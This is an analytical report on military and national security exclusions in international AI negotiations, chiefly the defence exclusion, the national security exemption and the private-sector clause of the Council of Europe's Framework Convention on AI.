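# Military and national security exclusions in international AI negotiations

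## What a negotiating mandate is and how defence is left out of one

Most international negotiations on artificial intelligence (AI) leave out military uses, and many leave out national security as well. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024 that does not cover national defence. The European Union's AI Act also has a military exclusion, and several UN General Assembly resolutions on AI cover only the "non-military domain". Governments deal with military AI in separate talks and resolutions. They often decide to leave defence out before anyone drafts an article, in the instruction that starts a negotiation.

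### Who issues a mandate and what it fixes

A negotiating mandate is an instruction from a parent body or a government that sets what a negotiation may cover. It often also sets the form of the result, the deadline and the rule for taking decisions.

The parent body for the Council of Europe's convention was the Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), the Committee of Ministers set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence for 2022–2024, and on 30 June 2022 told it to proceed speedily with a legally binding text. (The Council of the European Union, where ministers of EU member states meet, is a different body from the Council of Europe.) The instruction already required the text to be a convention or framework convention, to be based on the Council of Europe's own standards on human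 rights, democracy and the rule of law, to concentrate on general principles, and to be open to states from outside the organisation.

Delegations also have their own mandates. The same EU decision authorised the European Commission to negotiate for the Union on the basis of written directives. The 24 draft directives in the European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) do not mention defence, but two call for compatibility with the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. Babická and Giacomin write in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that the Commission later lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed only for national security and defence, in line with the Act. A mandate may therefore introduce a limit on defence by referring to another law, even if it does not mention defence itself.

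Mandates can be very short, which leaves room for dispute. *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) gave the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum for arms control treaties, an agreed mandate of three sentences. It set up a committee to negotiate a verifiable ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium in nuclear weapons) and required it to report before the end of the 1995 session. Some delegations thought the committee could consider only future production, others wanted to include past production, and a third group also wanted to discuss how states manage the material. They reached consensus on the mandate by agreeing that it did not stop any delegation from raising any of these subjects, but no treaty has followed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, finds no substantive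 progress beyond occasional statements of support, and says that the nuclear weapon states still generally prefer a ban on new production alone.

### How a limit in the mandate reaches the final text

A delegate who dislikes a proposal can argue against it on the merits or object that the mandate does not cover it. The second approach is much easier because it requires no view on whether the proposal is a good idea, and where a negotiation decides by consensus, one or two determined states can use it to block the proposal.

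The UN talks on plastic pollution are a clear recent example from outside defence. The UN Environment Assembly launched them in 2022 with a mandate that refers to the full life cycle of plastic. Three years later, according to IISD's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025), delegates in Geneva were still arguing over whether the mandate covered plastic production. Some wanted a global target for sustainable production. Others wanted to delete the whole article, arguing that the treaty should combat pollution, not curtail production. The Nation Thailand's *Global plastics pact stalls, petroleum producers reject plastic reduction* names Saudi Arabia and Kuwait among the objectors. About 100 countries had pushed for production cuts, but the talks required consensus, so the objections blocked them.

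The Geneva session ended without a treaty. CNA reported in *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) that in October 2026 the chair thought a deal possible the following March, although the original timeline was two years from 2022. The chair's later informal text has a scope provision under which the treaty "does not apply to hydrocarbons", the oil and gas from which most plastic is made. Ocean Conservancy condemned the change in *A Gut Punch*, a December 2026 press release. States have not agreed to this text and may reject it, but the argument over what negotiators were allowed to discuss has led to a draft limit on what the treaty will cover.

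The objection worked there even though the mandate was fairly broad. It should be stronger where the mandate or the organisation's statute explicitly excludes defence, because that leaves little to dispute. The exclusion may also affect who takes part. For the AI convention, the Commission had to consult the Council of the European Union's working party on telecommunications and the information society. Defence officials had no obvious place in that arrangement, and presumably few people in it would have thought to raise a military question.

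### Three places to leave defence out

A "carve-out" is any provision that keeps a subject out of a mandate or an agreement. A carve-out for defence can appear in the organisation's founding statute, in the mandate for the particular negotiation, or in the agreement's scope clause, the article that defines which activities and actors the agreement covers.

Limits on a negotiating mandate are hardest to change when they come from an organisation's founding treaty. The Council of Europe's statute puts national defence outside the organisation's remit, and under the Treaty on European Union national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. A committee within such an organisation cannot lift the limit, because the member states would have to amend the treaty.

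The General Assembly has no such bar on defence matters. The mandate that Shannon reported, for negotiations on fissile material for nuclear weapons, rested on an Assembly resolution. When the Assembly confines a resolution on AI to civilian uses, it makes a political choice, and it does not always make that choice. Its resolution 79/239 of December 2024 is about AI in the military domain.

Negotiators can also write a carve-out into the scope clause without being told to. This happens in talks on non-military subjects too. IISD records that delegates in the plastics talks discussed a general exclusion for the protection of national security. The three kinds of limit can also apply together. The AI convention's defence clause takes its wording from the Council of Europe's statute, according to the official explanatory report, which Rotenberg (2025) reprints in *Framework Convention on Artificial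 Intelligence and Human Rights*. Because of the statute, deleting the clause would not have given the Council any power over defence.

### Exclusions, permissive exemptions and self-judging exemptions

The wording of a carve-out decides who is bound. An *exclusion* puts a subject outside the agreement for every party. An invented example:

> This Agreement does not apply to national defence.

A party could still regulate its army's AI at home, but under the agreement it would have no obligations to the other parties on that subject, and they would have no basis for asking about it.

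A *permissive exemption* lets each party choose:

> A Party may decide not to apply this Agreement to activities that protect its national security.

A party that does not use the exemption stays bound. The agreement could then cover one country's intelligence service and not its neighbour's.

An exemption is *self-judging* when the state that invokes it also decides whether it applies:

> A Party need not apply this Agreement to any activity that it considers necessary for its national security.

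The words "it considers" are important because without them, a court with jurisdiction could ask whether the activity really concerned national security. Eichberger (2024), in *Self-judgment in international law*, traces how courts came to read such clauses this way. The standard model is Article XXI(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, which protects any action that a party "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the United States relied on a security clause in a 1956 friendship treaty that covered only "necessary" measures. The International Court of Justice contrasted this with the GATT wording and held that it could review the American claim. When foreign investors later sued Argentina over its measures in the financial crisis of 2001–2002, Argentina argued that a similar clause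 in an investment treaty was self-judging, but every tribunal rejected the argument.

Even the express wording does not give a state complete discretion. Courts have begun to check whether a state invoked such a clause in good faith, and some governments have responded by drafting clauses that try to exclude this review too. If an agreement provides for no court or tribunal that can hear the case, the state invoking an exemption has the final say in practice, largely regardless of how the exemption is drafted.

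### Defence, security and the non-military domain

*National defence* covers armed forces, weapons and military operations. Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, count military spending, weaponry, alliances and the conduct of operations among the defence matters outside the Council of Europe's competence. *National security* is wider and has no agreed boundary. It means protecting the state against serious threats, and includes intelligence work and some policing and cyber operations. Some General Assembly resolutions cover only AI in the *non-military domain*, meaning civilian AI, but do not define the term.

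An army might use AI to flag irregular payments in its payroll. A clause on "matters relating to national defence" would plausibly cover this system, because the army runs it and pay is military spending. But the software does the same job as a hospital's payroll software, and if the army bought a standard product, a clause limited to systems developed exclusively for military purposes would not cover it. The case for excluding it on national security grounds looks weak. Whether it belongs to the "non-military domain" depends on whether "domain" refers to the system's owner or its use, and the term is undefined.

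An intelligence agency's model for translating intercepted calls into English is a central case of national security. It is probably not national defence, unless the agency belongs to the armed forces or the intercepts feed a military operation. If the agency is civilian, the model seems to fall within the non-military domain on an ordinary reading. A General Assembly resolution limited to that domain would then cover the model, even though a national security exemption would exclude it.

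The third example is a commercial model licensed to a defence ministry, which might use it to summarise contracts or to help plan strikes. The same model serves banks and schools, which makes it *dual-use*, the term for technology that serves both civilian and military purposes. In its comment on the national security exemption, the explanatory report that Rotenberg reprints keeps a dual-use system within the convention insofar as its intended uses are unrelated to national security. The convention would then cover the bank's use but exclude some or all of the ministry's. This approach is hard to apply to the work done before the model has a customer. The military part of that work can't be separated out, because the developer trains the model once, runs many of its safety tests once, and guards one set of weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

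### General-purpose models and frontier risk

The commercial model in the last example is a *general-purpose AI model*, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many different systems. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are examples. *Frontier risk* is the risk of very large harm from the most capable of these models through misuse (such as a group using one to help make a biological weapon), accident, or loss of human control.

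These harms depend heavily on what the model can do and how well its developer has tested and secured it, and less on the customer's sector. A rule on testing before release, or on protecting the weights from theft, would apply to the same model whether the buyer was a bank or an air force. A civilian forum therefore has some influence over models that armed forces also use. It has much less, and possibly none, if a state trains a comparable model inside a military programme.

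### Why states leave defence out, and the complaint against it

Secrecy is probably the most familiar reason for leaving defence out of a mandate. A government can hardly negotiate limits on a military capability without revealing something about it, and inspection would reveal more. In trade law, GATT's Article XXI has long let a party withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Governments also appeal to sovereignty, since they regard national defence as theirs alone to decide. The Council of the European Union repeated this point about national security in the decision that opened the AI talks.

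Another argument is that arms control belongs in other forums, which have their own experience and procedures. The choice of forum mattered in the fissile material case, where states had to agree on the Conference on Disarmament before they could settle the mandate. This argument is easier to check than most, because it holds only if another forum takes up what the first one leaves out.

The last common reason for excluding defence is that states might not reach agreement otherwise. A state may sign rules for civilian AI that it would refuse if they also applied to its armed forces. Eichberger notes that people defend self-judging clauses similarly, as a "safety valve" for states under heavy political or economic pressure.

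Critics reply that the carve-outs remove the rules where people may need them most. Babická and Giacomin argue that states could define security and defence too broadly to justify human rights violations, and that technology developed for armed forces often finds civilian uses later, sometimes unexpectedly. Defenders can answer that a carve-out from one agreement leaves other law in place. The convention requires national security activities to be consistent with international law, and its explanatory report says that international law still covers AI in national defence. Babická and Giacomin accept that human rights law continues to apply to defence, but they still see a considerable gap in protection.

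Their complaint concerns human rights. Frontier risk raises a further problem. A rule that binds only civilian developers might fail if a military laboratory can create the same danger, or if a state can move a project there to escape the rule. Can a forum that may not discuss military uses still negotiate effective limits on the gravest risks of advanced AI? The answer may be different for a terrorist's misuse of a commercial model than for a race between two armed forces, for example. It will also depend on where each exclusion appears, who decides its scope, and how it treats a model with both civilian and military users.

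## The defence and national security clauses of the Council of Europe convention

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence contains an exclusion for national defence and a permissive exemption for national security. The defence exclusion repeats a limit the organisation has had since 1949. The negotiators wrote the national security exemption during the talks and still had four competing versions of it in December 2023.

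### The committee and its records

In 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up a temporary committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. One option it considered was a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable room in applying them. The temporary committee expected states to accept such a treaty more readily than a detailed one.

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the convention. According to the Explanatory Report (2024), the official commentary on the treaty, the 46 member states were joined by 11 observer states from outside the organisation: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also had observer status. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

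It is hard to find out which government argued for what, because the public papers from the plenary sessions do not record states' positions and the smaller drafting group met in confidence. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the committee's secretariat told her the preparatory works are not open to the public. The history of the two clauses therefore comes mostly from the committee's published drafts, and also from a set of written comments from September 2022, which a civil liberties group put online with Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

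The Explanatory Report helps interpret the final text, but it has limited weight. Its opening paragraphs state that it is not an authoritative interpretation. Stoyanova treats it as a supplementary means of interpretation, or as part of the context in which a lawyer should read the treaty.

### The defence exclusion and the 1949 Statute

Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's official treaty text (2024) reads in full: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Paragraph 36 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report traces the language to Article 1(d) of the Statute of the Council of Europe, the treaty that founded the organisation in 1949, about 70 years before the talks on AI. The Statute's sentence is the same except that it ends with "the Council of Europe" instead of "this Convention".

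The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), which the committee's chair proposed in June 2022, excluded AI systems "used for purposes related to national defense". The draft of December 2023 had almost the same phrase. Both drafts made the exclusion depend on what the system was used for, whereas the final wording covers any "matter" related to national defence, which is probably wider. The army's payroll software from the earlier example might have stayed within the treaty under the zero draft, on the ground that paying salaries is not a defence purpose.

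Neither Article 3 nor the official commentary on it defines "national defence". In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan had already asked what "national defense" meant in comparison with the broader term "national security". It also doubted that anyone could sharply separate a system's intended applications during design or development, because AI systems are generally dual-use. The final wording avoids this second difficulty only by no longer mentioning design and development.

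The International Commission of Jurists asked the committee to delete the exclusion. It accepted that defence lies outside the Council of Europe's competence, but pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), the Council's central human rights treaty, still applies to defence. Article 15 of the ECHR allows states to suspend some rights in time of war, which would be pointless if the treaty did not apply in wartime.

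The Statute clearly prevented the committee from writing rules for armies. It is less clear that the Statute required a clause exempting armies from general rules for all public authorities, since the member states had concluded the ECHR within the same organisation and under the same limit. Without Article 3(4), it might have been possible to argue that the convention's general duties applied to some military systems, and the drafters presumably wanted to rule that out.

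ALLAI, a civil society group that works on AI, made a more modest proposal in the same set of comments. It accepted the exclusion as a consequence of the Council of Europe's mandate, but suggested adding a passage in which the parties would acknowledge the risks of autonomous weapons and AI arms races and commit to pursuing further binding agreements elsewhere. The preamble and scope clause of the final treaty contain nothing like this. The passage would have imposed no rule on any army, so the Statute probably did not prevent its inclusion. It would also have strengthened the usual argument that military questions belong in another forum, because the parties would have promised to pursue agreements in one.

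### The national security exemption, phrase by phrase

Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe convention is longer and more qualified. It begins by providing that a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to certain activities, which makes the exemption permissive.

Article 3(2) does not require a party to announce whether it uses the exemption, so the other parties may never learn that a government relies on it, or for which systems. The preceding paragraph, by contrast, requires each party to lodge a declaration, a formal statement made on signing or ratifying, about how it will deal with private companies.

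The exemption covers "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems", from planning and data collection to retirement. The activities must be "related to the protection of" a party's "national security interests". Babická and Giacomin misquote the last phrase as "national interests", which would allow a party to exempt its trade or energy policy. The actual wording is narrower, but "related to" still requires only a loose connection, because an activity can relate to the protection of national security without being necessary for it.

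The word "its" probably matters too. A company that sells a surveillance system to a foreign intelligence agency serves the foreign state's security interests, so the exporting state would have some trouble relying on security interests of its own.

Under the rest of the sentence, a party may use the exemption "with the understanding that such activities are conducted" in line with "applicable international law", including human rights obligations. The standard differs between parties because they have accepted different treaties. France has to comply with the ECHR, which the United States cannot join, so an American agency would have to look to other instruments, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

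The activities must also respect the party's own "democratic institutions and processes". An influence operation against another country's election would not obviously breach this requirement, though other rules of international law might forbid it.

### Four versions in December 2023

The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023 contained four proposals for the national security clause. Square brackets in the draft marked wording that had not yet been agreed.

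| Version | What a party may do | Only "essential" interests? | Foreign intelligence | How the clause refers to international law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Leave the convention unapplied | Yes | Named | "if such activities are conducted" lawfully |
| Option A2 | Leave the convention unapplied | Yes | Named, in brackets | "if such activities are conducted" lawfully |
| Option B | Take measures that "it determines are necessary" | No | Not named | Measures "consistent with" the party's obligations |
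| Option C | Restrict provisions where activities are "necessary" | Yes | Not named | "if such activities are conducted" lawfully |
| Final Article 3(2) | Leave the convention unapplied | No | Not named | "with the understanding that" they are lawful |

The final clause is closest to option A but looser. Option A applied to the use of AI "to protect essential national security interests". The word "essential", which also appears in the GATT's security exception, would have obliged a government to argue that an important interest was at stake, not merely that its activity related to security. The final clause omits the word, so routine work such as vetting officials for access to secret files should qualify quite easily.

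The final text also omits the reference to foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence. Intelligence work is still exempt, because it falls within any ordinary meaning of national security. The omission may even help governments that want to use AI for surveillance at home. If the clause had given foreign intelligence as its example, critics could have argued that domestic surveillance was less clearly exempt.

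Option B, which the negotiators did not adopt, was the only version with self-judging language, because it protected whatever measures a party "determines are necessary". The earlier cases on security clauses suggest that a court with jurisdiction could therefore ask whether an activity really related to national security. But the convention leaves its follow-up to a Conference of the Parties, which consists of government representatives. Even the zero draft would have sent a dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice only if the parties concerned agreed. A government's own view of its national security will usually be final, much as it would have been under option B.

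The change from "if" to "with the understanding that" is harder to assess. Suppose an intelligence service runs a facial recognition programme that violates the right to privacy. Under option A, the programme would not qualify for the exemption, because the government had not met the condition. The state would breach the AI convention as well as human rights law, and it would have to meet the convention's duties on oversight and accountability.

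In the final text, the phrase "with the understanding that" could mean that the other parties accepted the exemption on the basis of lawful conduct, so that an unlawful programme loses it. It could also be a reminder of existing obligations, in which case an unlawful programme breaches human rights law but stays exempt from the convention. The official French version, "étant entendu que", is equally ambiguous.

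The second reading seems more likely. Paragraph 32 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says the exemption applies "only if and insofar" as the activities relate to the protection of national security, which is a condition on their purpose. The same paragraph requires activities to comply with international law, because many human rights treaties already cover national security, but it does not mention losing the exemption if they do not.

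The stronger wording might have made little practical difference, however. Somebody would first have had to establish that a secret programme was unlawful.

### Contractors, dual-use systems and ordinary policing

Paragraph 32 also makes clear that the exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity, which the treaty text leaves open. The exemption can therefore cover an intelligence service's contractor as well as the service itself, and apparently also a company that trains a model for the service.

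The exemption depends on the purpose for which a system is used, so the convention still covers a dual-use system when it is used for other purposes. A government cannot exempt a hospital's diagnostic software just because an intelligence agency has bought a copy.

Ordinary policing also remains covered, but only as long as national security interests "are not at stake". The commentary refers to "regular law enforcement activities", which include preventing, investigating and prosecuting crimes, including threats to public security. Public security is therefore not the same as national security, although the commentary does not explain how to distinguish the two. A burglary investigation is clearly covered, but an investigation into a planned bombing could be both a criminal and a national security matter, and the government running it will normally decide how to classify it.

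### Who wanted what

The zero draft of June 2022 excluded defence but had no national security exemption. It mentioned national security only as one of several grounds for restricting four procedural rights, such as the right to human review of a decision. By December 2023 the committee was choosing between four exemptions. The Global Governance Institute, a Brussels think tank, later counted national security and defence among the most divisive questions of the talks in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*. It also described a trade-off in human rights treaties between strict obligations and the number of states that join. A permissive exemption is one way to deal with that trade-off, because a reluctant state can then join while giving up almost nothing.

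The evidence about the United States, which commentators often blame for this clause, concerns the drafting procedure more than the clause itself. Statewatch, citing reports by the news site Euractiv, writes that the United States asked for a closed drafting group so that countries' positions would not become public. The secretariat recorded the proposal as agreed, although the committee had made no formal decision. Anonymous sources attributed this to American pressure and to the Council of Europe's interest in having the United States sign the convention.

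The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, adds in *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy* that observer states sat in the drafting sessions while civil society did not. The United States, one of the observers, reportedly argued for a narrow approach to private companies, but that was a separate dispute over scope. The public record does not connect any observer state with any of the four national security options. The very large intelligence services of the United States are a reason to suspect that it wanted a broad exemption, but this remains a guess.

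In August 2022, according to Statewatch, the European Commission told EU member states to stop engaging in the negotiations for the time being, because it wanted to finish the AI Act first. Two months later, the member states considered two versions of the Commission's negotiating directives, which the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) presents side by side. One version restated that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and did not ask the Commission to align the convention's scope with the AI Act. The other told the Commission to seek consistency with the Act "also as regards the scope". According to the accompanying note, this meant that the convention should not address national security, contrary to the zero draft, because the Act excluded it.

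The choice also affected who would represent the EU. If the convention covered national security, part of it would fall under the member states' authority, so the first version of the decision required the Commission and the governments to cooperate closely on shared matters. The second version omitted this requirement. Excluding national security would therefore have simplified the Commission's job, regardless of any view on intelligence services.

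The ministers' November 2022 decision repeats the point about national responsibility, which suggests the first version prevailed at least in that respect. Babická and Giacomin report that the Commission nevertheless went on to lobby for an exclusion that matched the Act's. It instead got a permissive exemption for national security, which leaves EU governments about as free as an exclusion would have.

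Civil society groups mostly opposed any broad exemption. In September 2023, they urged governments to leave national security out of the treaty or to limit references to it (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). They warned that the proposed exemptions could help authoritarian governments.

The Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations (CINGO), which represents such groups within the Council of Europe, set out its case in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023). Its argument started from the European Convention on Human Rights, which every state must ratify to join the Council. ECNL, the legal centre that represented CINGO on the committee, lists seven other organisations that endorsed the statement, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials.

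CINGO repeated its objection in the spring of 2024, when the Parliamentary Assembly was preparing an opinion on the finished draft. The Assembly consists of members of national parliaments and advises the Committee of Ministers. It warmly welcomed the draft but proposed several amendments. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, one of them would have limited states' ability to restrict the convention on national security grounds. The ministers adopted the treaty in May without requiring that use of the exemption be necessary or proportionate.

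### The human rights objection and the reply

Babická and Giacomin object that the exemption departs from how the ECHR handles national security. The ECHR allows governments to restrict several rights, including privacy and freedom of expression, to protect national security. Any such restriction must have a basis in law, and the government must show that it is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights then usually examines whether the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim.

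Each restriction therefore needs its own justification. Babická and Giacomin concede that the Court has been inconsistent and has sometimes given governments wide latitude, but a government still has to give its reasons. Under Article 3(2), by contrast, a government only has to classify an activity as national security, and the whole convention stops applying to it.

Article 8 of the Council of Europe's zero draft allowed restrictions for national security only on the four procedural rights, and only "where necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". Intelligence services would have remained subject to the rest of the treaty, including its rules on risk assessment. ALLAI still feared that such broad grounds for restriction could completely undermine the rights, and the International Commission of Jurists objected that they could restrict a person's right to an effective remedy.

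Defenders of Article 3(2) can argue that it takes away nobody's rights. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the convention is meant to help states apply their existing human rights obligations, not to create new rights or obligations. An intelligence service that uses AI remains bound by the ECHR. Paragraph 32 of the report restates that interference with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and, where the relevant treaty requires it, be necessary and proportionate.

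This reply is correct about rights, but it omits the practical duties that the convention adds. Parties must ensure transparency, oversight and accountability for adverse effects, and must manage risks. These duties apply before anyone has suffered harm. A human rights court mostly acts after a complaint, and people rarely know that an intelligence service's software has singled them out. Oversight in advance is therefore probably more valuable in intelligence work than in most other settings.

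The convention requires only transparency and oversight "tailored to the specific contexts and risks", so a party could plausibly meet the duty through a security-cleared inspector who reports in private. This could address a government's concern that openness about its methods would help the people it watches. The need for secrecy justifies special procedures for intelligence services, but it does not seem to justify exempting them from the convention's other requirements.

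The reply is also weaker outside Europe, because the European Court of Human Rights has jurisdiction over all 46 member states but none of the 11 observer states. If an observer state joins the convention and uses the exemption, people there depend on its domestic courts and any other treaties that bind it.

The convention might still influence intelligence work indirectly. Stoyanova notes that the Strasbourg Court regularly draws on other treaties when it interprets the ECHR, and she expects the convention's principles to guide the development of human rights standards. The Court could use those principles in a case about an intelligence service's AI system, even if the state had never applied the convention to that service. This would depend on the judges and on a suitable case reaching them.

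### An example: one surveillance system at a border

A member state might install cameras and drones along a land border. A private company would supply software that detects people, follows their movements and compares their faces with a watch list. The border police would use the software to find smugglers and people who cross without permission. The civilian intelligence service would search the same video for suspected foreign agents.

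The police are a public authority, so the convention applies to their use of the system, and to the company insofar as it operates the system on their behalf. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists border control and policing among the settings that parties should consider when they assess risks. The state would have to provide for oversight of the system and accountability for its errors, such as mistaking a farm worker for a wanted smuggler.

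When an intelligence service searches images to identify people for national security purposes, the state may leave those searches outside the AI convention. The exemption also covers searches that a company's engineers run for the service. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies, so the service would need a legal basis for the searches and a good reason for keeping the images. But the AI convention would not require anyone to check how often the searches identify the wrong person.

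The exemption is harder to apply to the shared components. The company trained one face-matching model for both customers. Because the police are among its intended users, the convention should still cover the model's development and testing to that extent. If the intelligence service then lowers the match threshold, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing one agent, the state may treat that change as exempt because it serves national security. Police who later receive alerts that the service generated with the lower threshold would be acting on results from a process that the convention did not cover. An officer who stops a traveller because of such an alert may not know which setting produced it.

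The government could also claim that the whole border system protects national security. That claim looks weak for a search for untaxed cigarettes, because the convention is still supposed to cover ordinary policing, but stronger if the neighbouring state is hostile and has sent saboteurs across before. Under option C, the government would have had to argue that the activities were necessary to protect an essential interest. Under the final text, they need only relate to national security, and the government need not tell the other parties that it has relied on the exemption.

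Finally, the government might transfer the drones to the army. Neither the treaty nor its commentary settles whether border patrol by soldiers counts as a matter relating to national defence. If it does, Article 3(4) would exclude the system from the convention, even though the drones and the software were the same.

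## Private companies and unreleased systems under the Council of Europe convention

The police and the intelligence service in the border example are public bodies, and the software company works for them. But most frontier risk comes from private companies, which build the most capable AI models and sell them largely to other businesses and to the public. Rules on governments' own use of AI would therefore miss much of the danger.

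Some of that danger arises before a company sells anything. A thief could steal a newly trained model's weights, and a model that can act by itself could do damage during a test. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. According to Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), the practices concern incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to.

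Article 3(1) of the Council of Europe convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. Article 3(3) excludes most research on unreleased systems from the convention for every party.

### A binding duty with a choice of means

Article 3(1)(a) of the Council of Europe convention requires each party to apply the convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors acting on their behalf. Under the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, "public authority" covers any public body, from a supranational organisation to a municipality, as well as any private person who exercises official powers. If a city hires a company to run software that decides benefit claims, the state must ensure that the company's work meets the convention's requirements.

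Article 3(1)(b) covers all other AI activities of private actors. Each party "shall address risks and impacts" from these activities in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose, which is to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The party must explain in a declaration whether it will do so by applying Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures", and how. Chapters II to VI contain most of the convention's substance, including the principles on transparency and accountability, the rules on remedies, and the duty to assess and reduce risks.

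Paragraphs 29 to 31 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report set out the limits of the choice. A party may decline to apply the chapters to companies, and it need not pass a new law, because administrative and even voluntary measures can be enough. But every party must address the risks, not merely acknowledge them. Each party must also lodge the declaration, which the Council's Secretary General immediately shares with the other parties, and it cannot use its choice to limit its existing human rights obligations.

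A party that did nothing about private AI would breach the convention, so the duty to address it is binding. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* cites Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group, whose view that the treaty is not especially binding because of its opt-in nature misdescribes this duty.

It may hold up better as a prediction. Paragraph 29 seems to let a government rely solely on a code of conduct that its largest developers have signed voluntarily. If one developer then ignored the code, the government would struggle to argue that it was still addressing the risk, but the other parties could do little beyond raising the matter with that government or at the Conference of the Parties. Lawyers at the law firm Bird & Bird, whom Computer Weekly also cites, found no strict enforcement criteria in the treaty.

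Chapters II to VI require each party to "adopt or maintain measures", so companies' duties come only from domestic law. A party's declaration determines how much that law must contain. If the party applies the chapters to companies, it has to provide for transparency, oversight, accountability and remedies in private AI as well as in public services. Otherwise, it can choose some of these measures or do something different, as long as the result is "appropriate".

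Parties can amend their declarations at any time, in either direction. The drafters hoped for stricter rules, and according to paragraph 30, they expect governments that do not apply the chapters to companies to develop their approaches as private-sector regulation evolves.

### How companies came to have a separate rule

The dispute over companies was public by June 2023, when the news site Euractiv reported an American-led push to exclude them, in an article that survives in a forum post, *From EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023). Six months later the Council of Europe's published draft contained three options:

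- Option A applied the convention to every AI activity with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whoever carried it out.
- Option B applied it directly to public authorities and entities acting for them. For private entities, each party would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
- Option C had a single rule on scope, like option A, but asked less of states in the private sector. They would take all appropriate measures, including legislation, for public authorities. For companies they would only "take steps to address progressively risks and impacts".

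The final text takes its structure from option B and the phrase "address risks and impacts" from option C. It omits "progressively", so a party cannot cite that word to justify delay. But it is weaker than option B in one respect, because option B required steps aimed at realising the convention itself, while the final text requires only that measures conform with the convention's object and purpose. None of the options included the declaration.

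By early 2024 the talks had reached a stalemate. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. They wanted an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover a country's companies only if its government chose to include them. The EU wanted an opt-out, under which companies would be covered unless their government excluded them. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* adds that the EU's opt-out applied only to certain obligations and had a time limit.

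These accounts come from law firms and journalists, and they differ slightly. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, on the final round in March 2024, names Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom as supporters of the American position, but not Israel. All of the accounts describe the United States as the leader of this group. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, also finds that the United States and the European Commission dominated the negotiations, and counts the treatment of the private sector among the key compromises.

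The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) wrote to the US government to oppose a carve-out for companies. Three technology industry groups replied with a letter urging Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, not to support binding requirements for the private sector. According to SIIA, one of the three, they feared that giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body could undermine American leadership in AI. CAIDP reports that after the talks ended, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent".

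The compromise has no default, so every party has to choose and tell the others what it chose. The Europeans made this concession largely to keep the United States in the treaty, which makes sense because the leading developers are American. But the Global Governance Institute doubted that the US Senate would ratify any major new human rights treaty. If it is right, the negotiators weakened the rule on companies for all parties to accommodate a country that may never ratify the treaty.

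### The declarations of Norway, Ukraine and the EU

By October 2026, only three signatories had filed declarations on private companies, according to the Dutch government's database entry for the Council of Europe convention. When Norway signed in September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025 without naming any. The EU also chose to apply the chapters when it ratified in May 2026.

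The EU's commitment is narrower than Norway's. It applies the chapters through the AI Act, which has its own exclusions for research, national security and military systems. The Council of the European Union's *Declarations of the European Union* (2025) covers private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, but does not mention developing or training them. The declaration may therefore not cover a company in Paris that has trained a model but not yet offered it to anyone, unless the company's own experiments count as "using" the model. The declaration adds that other EU law "may also apply", which commits the EU to very little.

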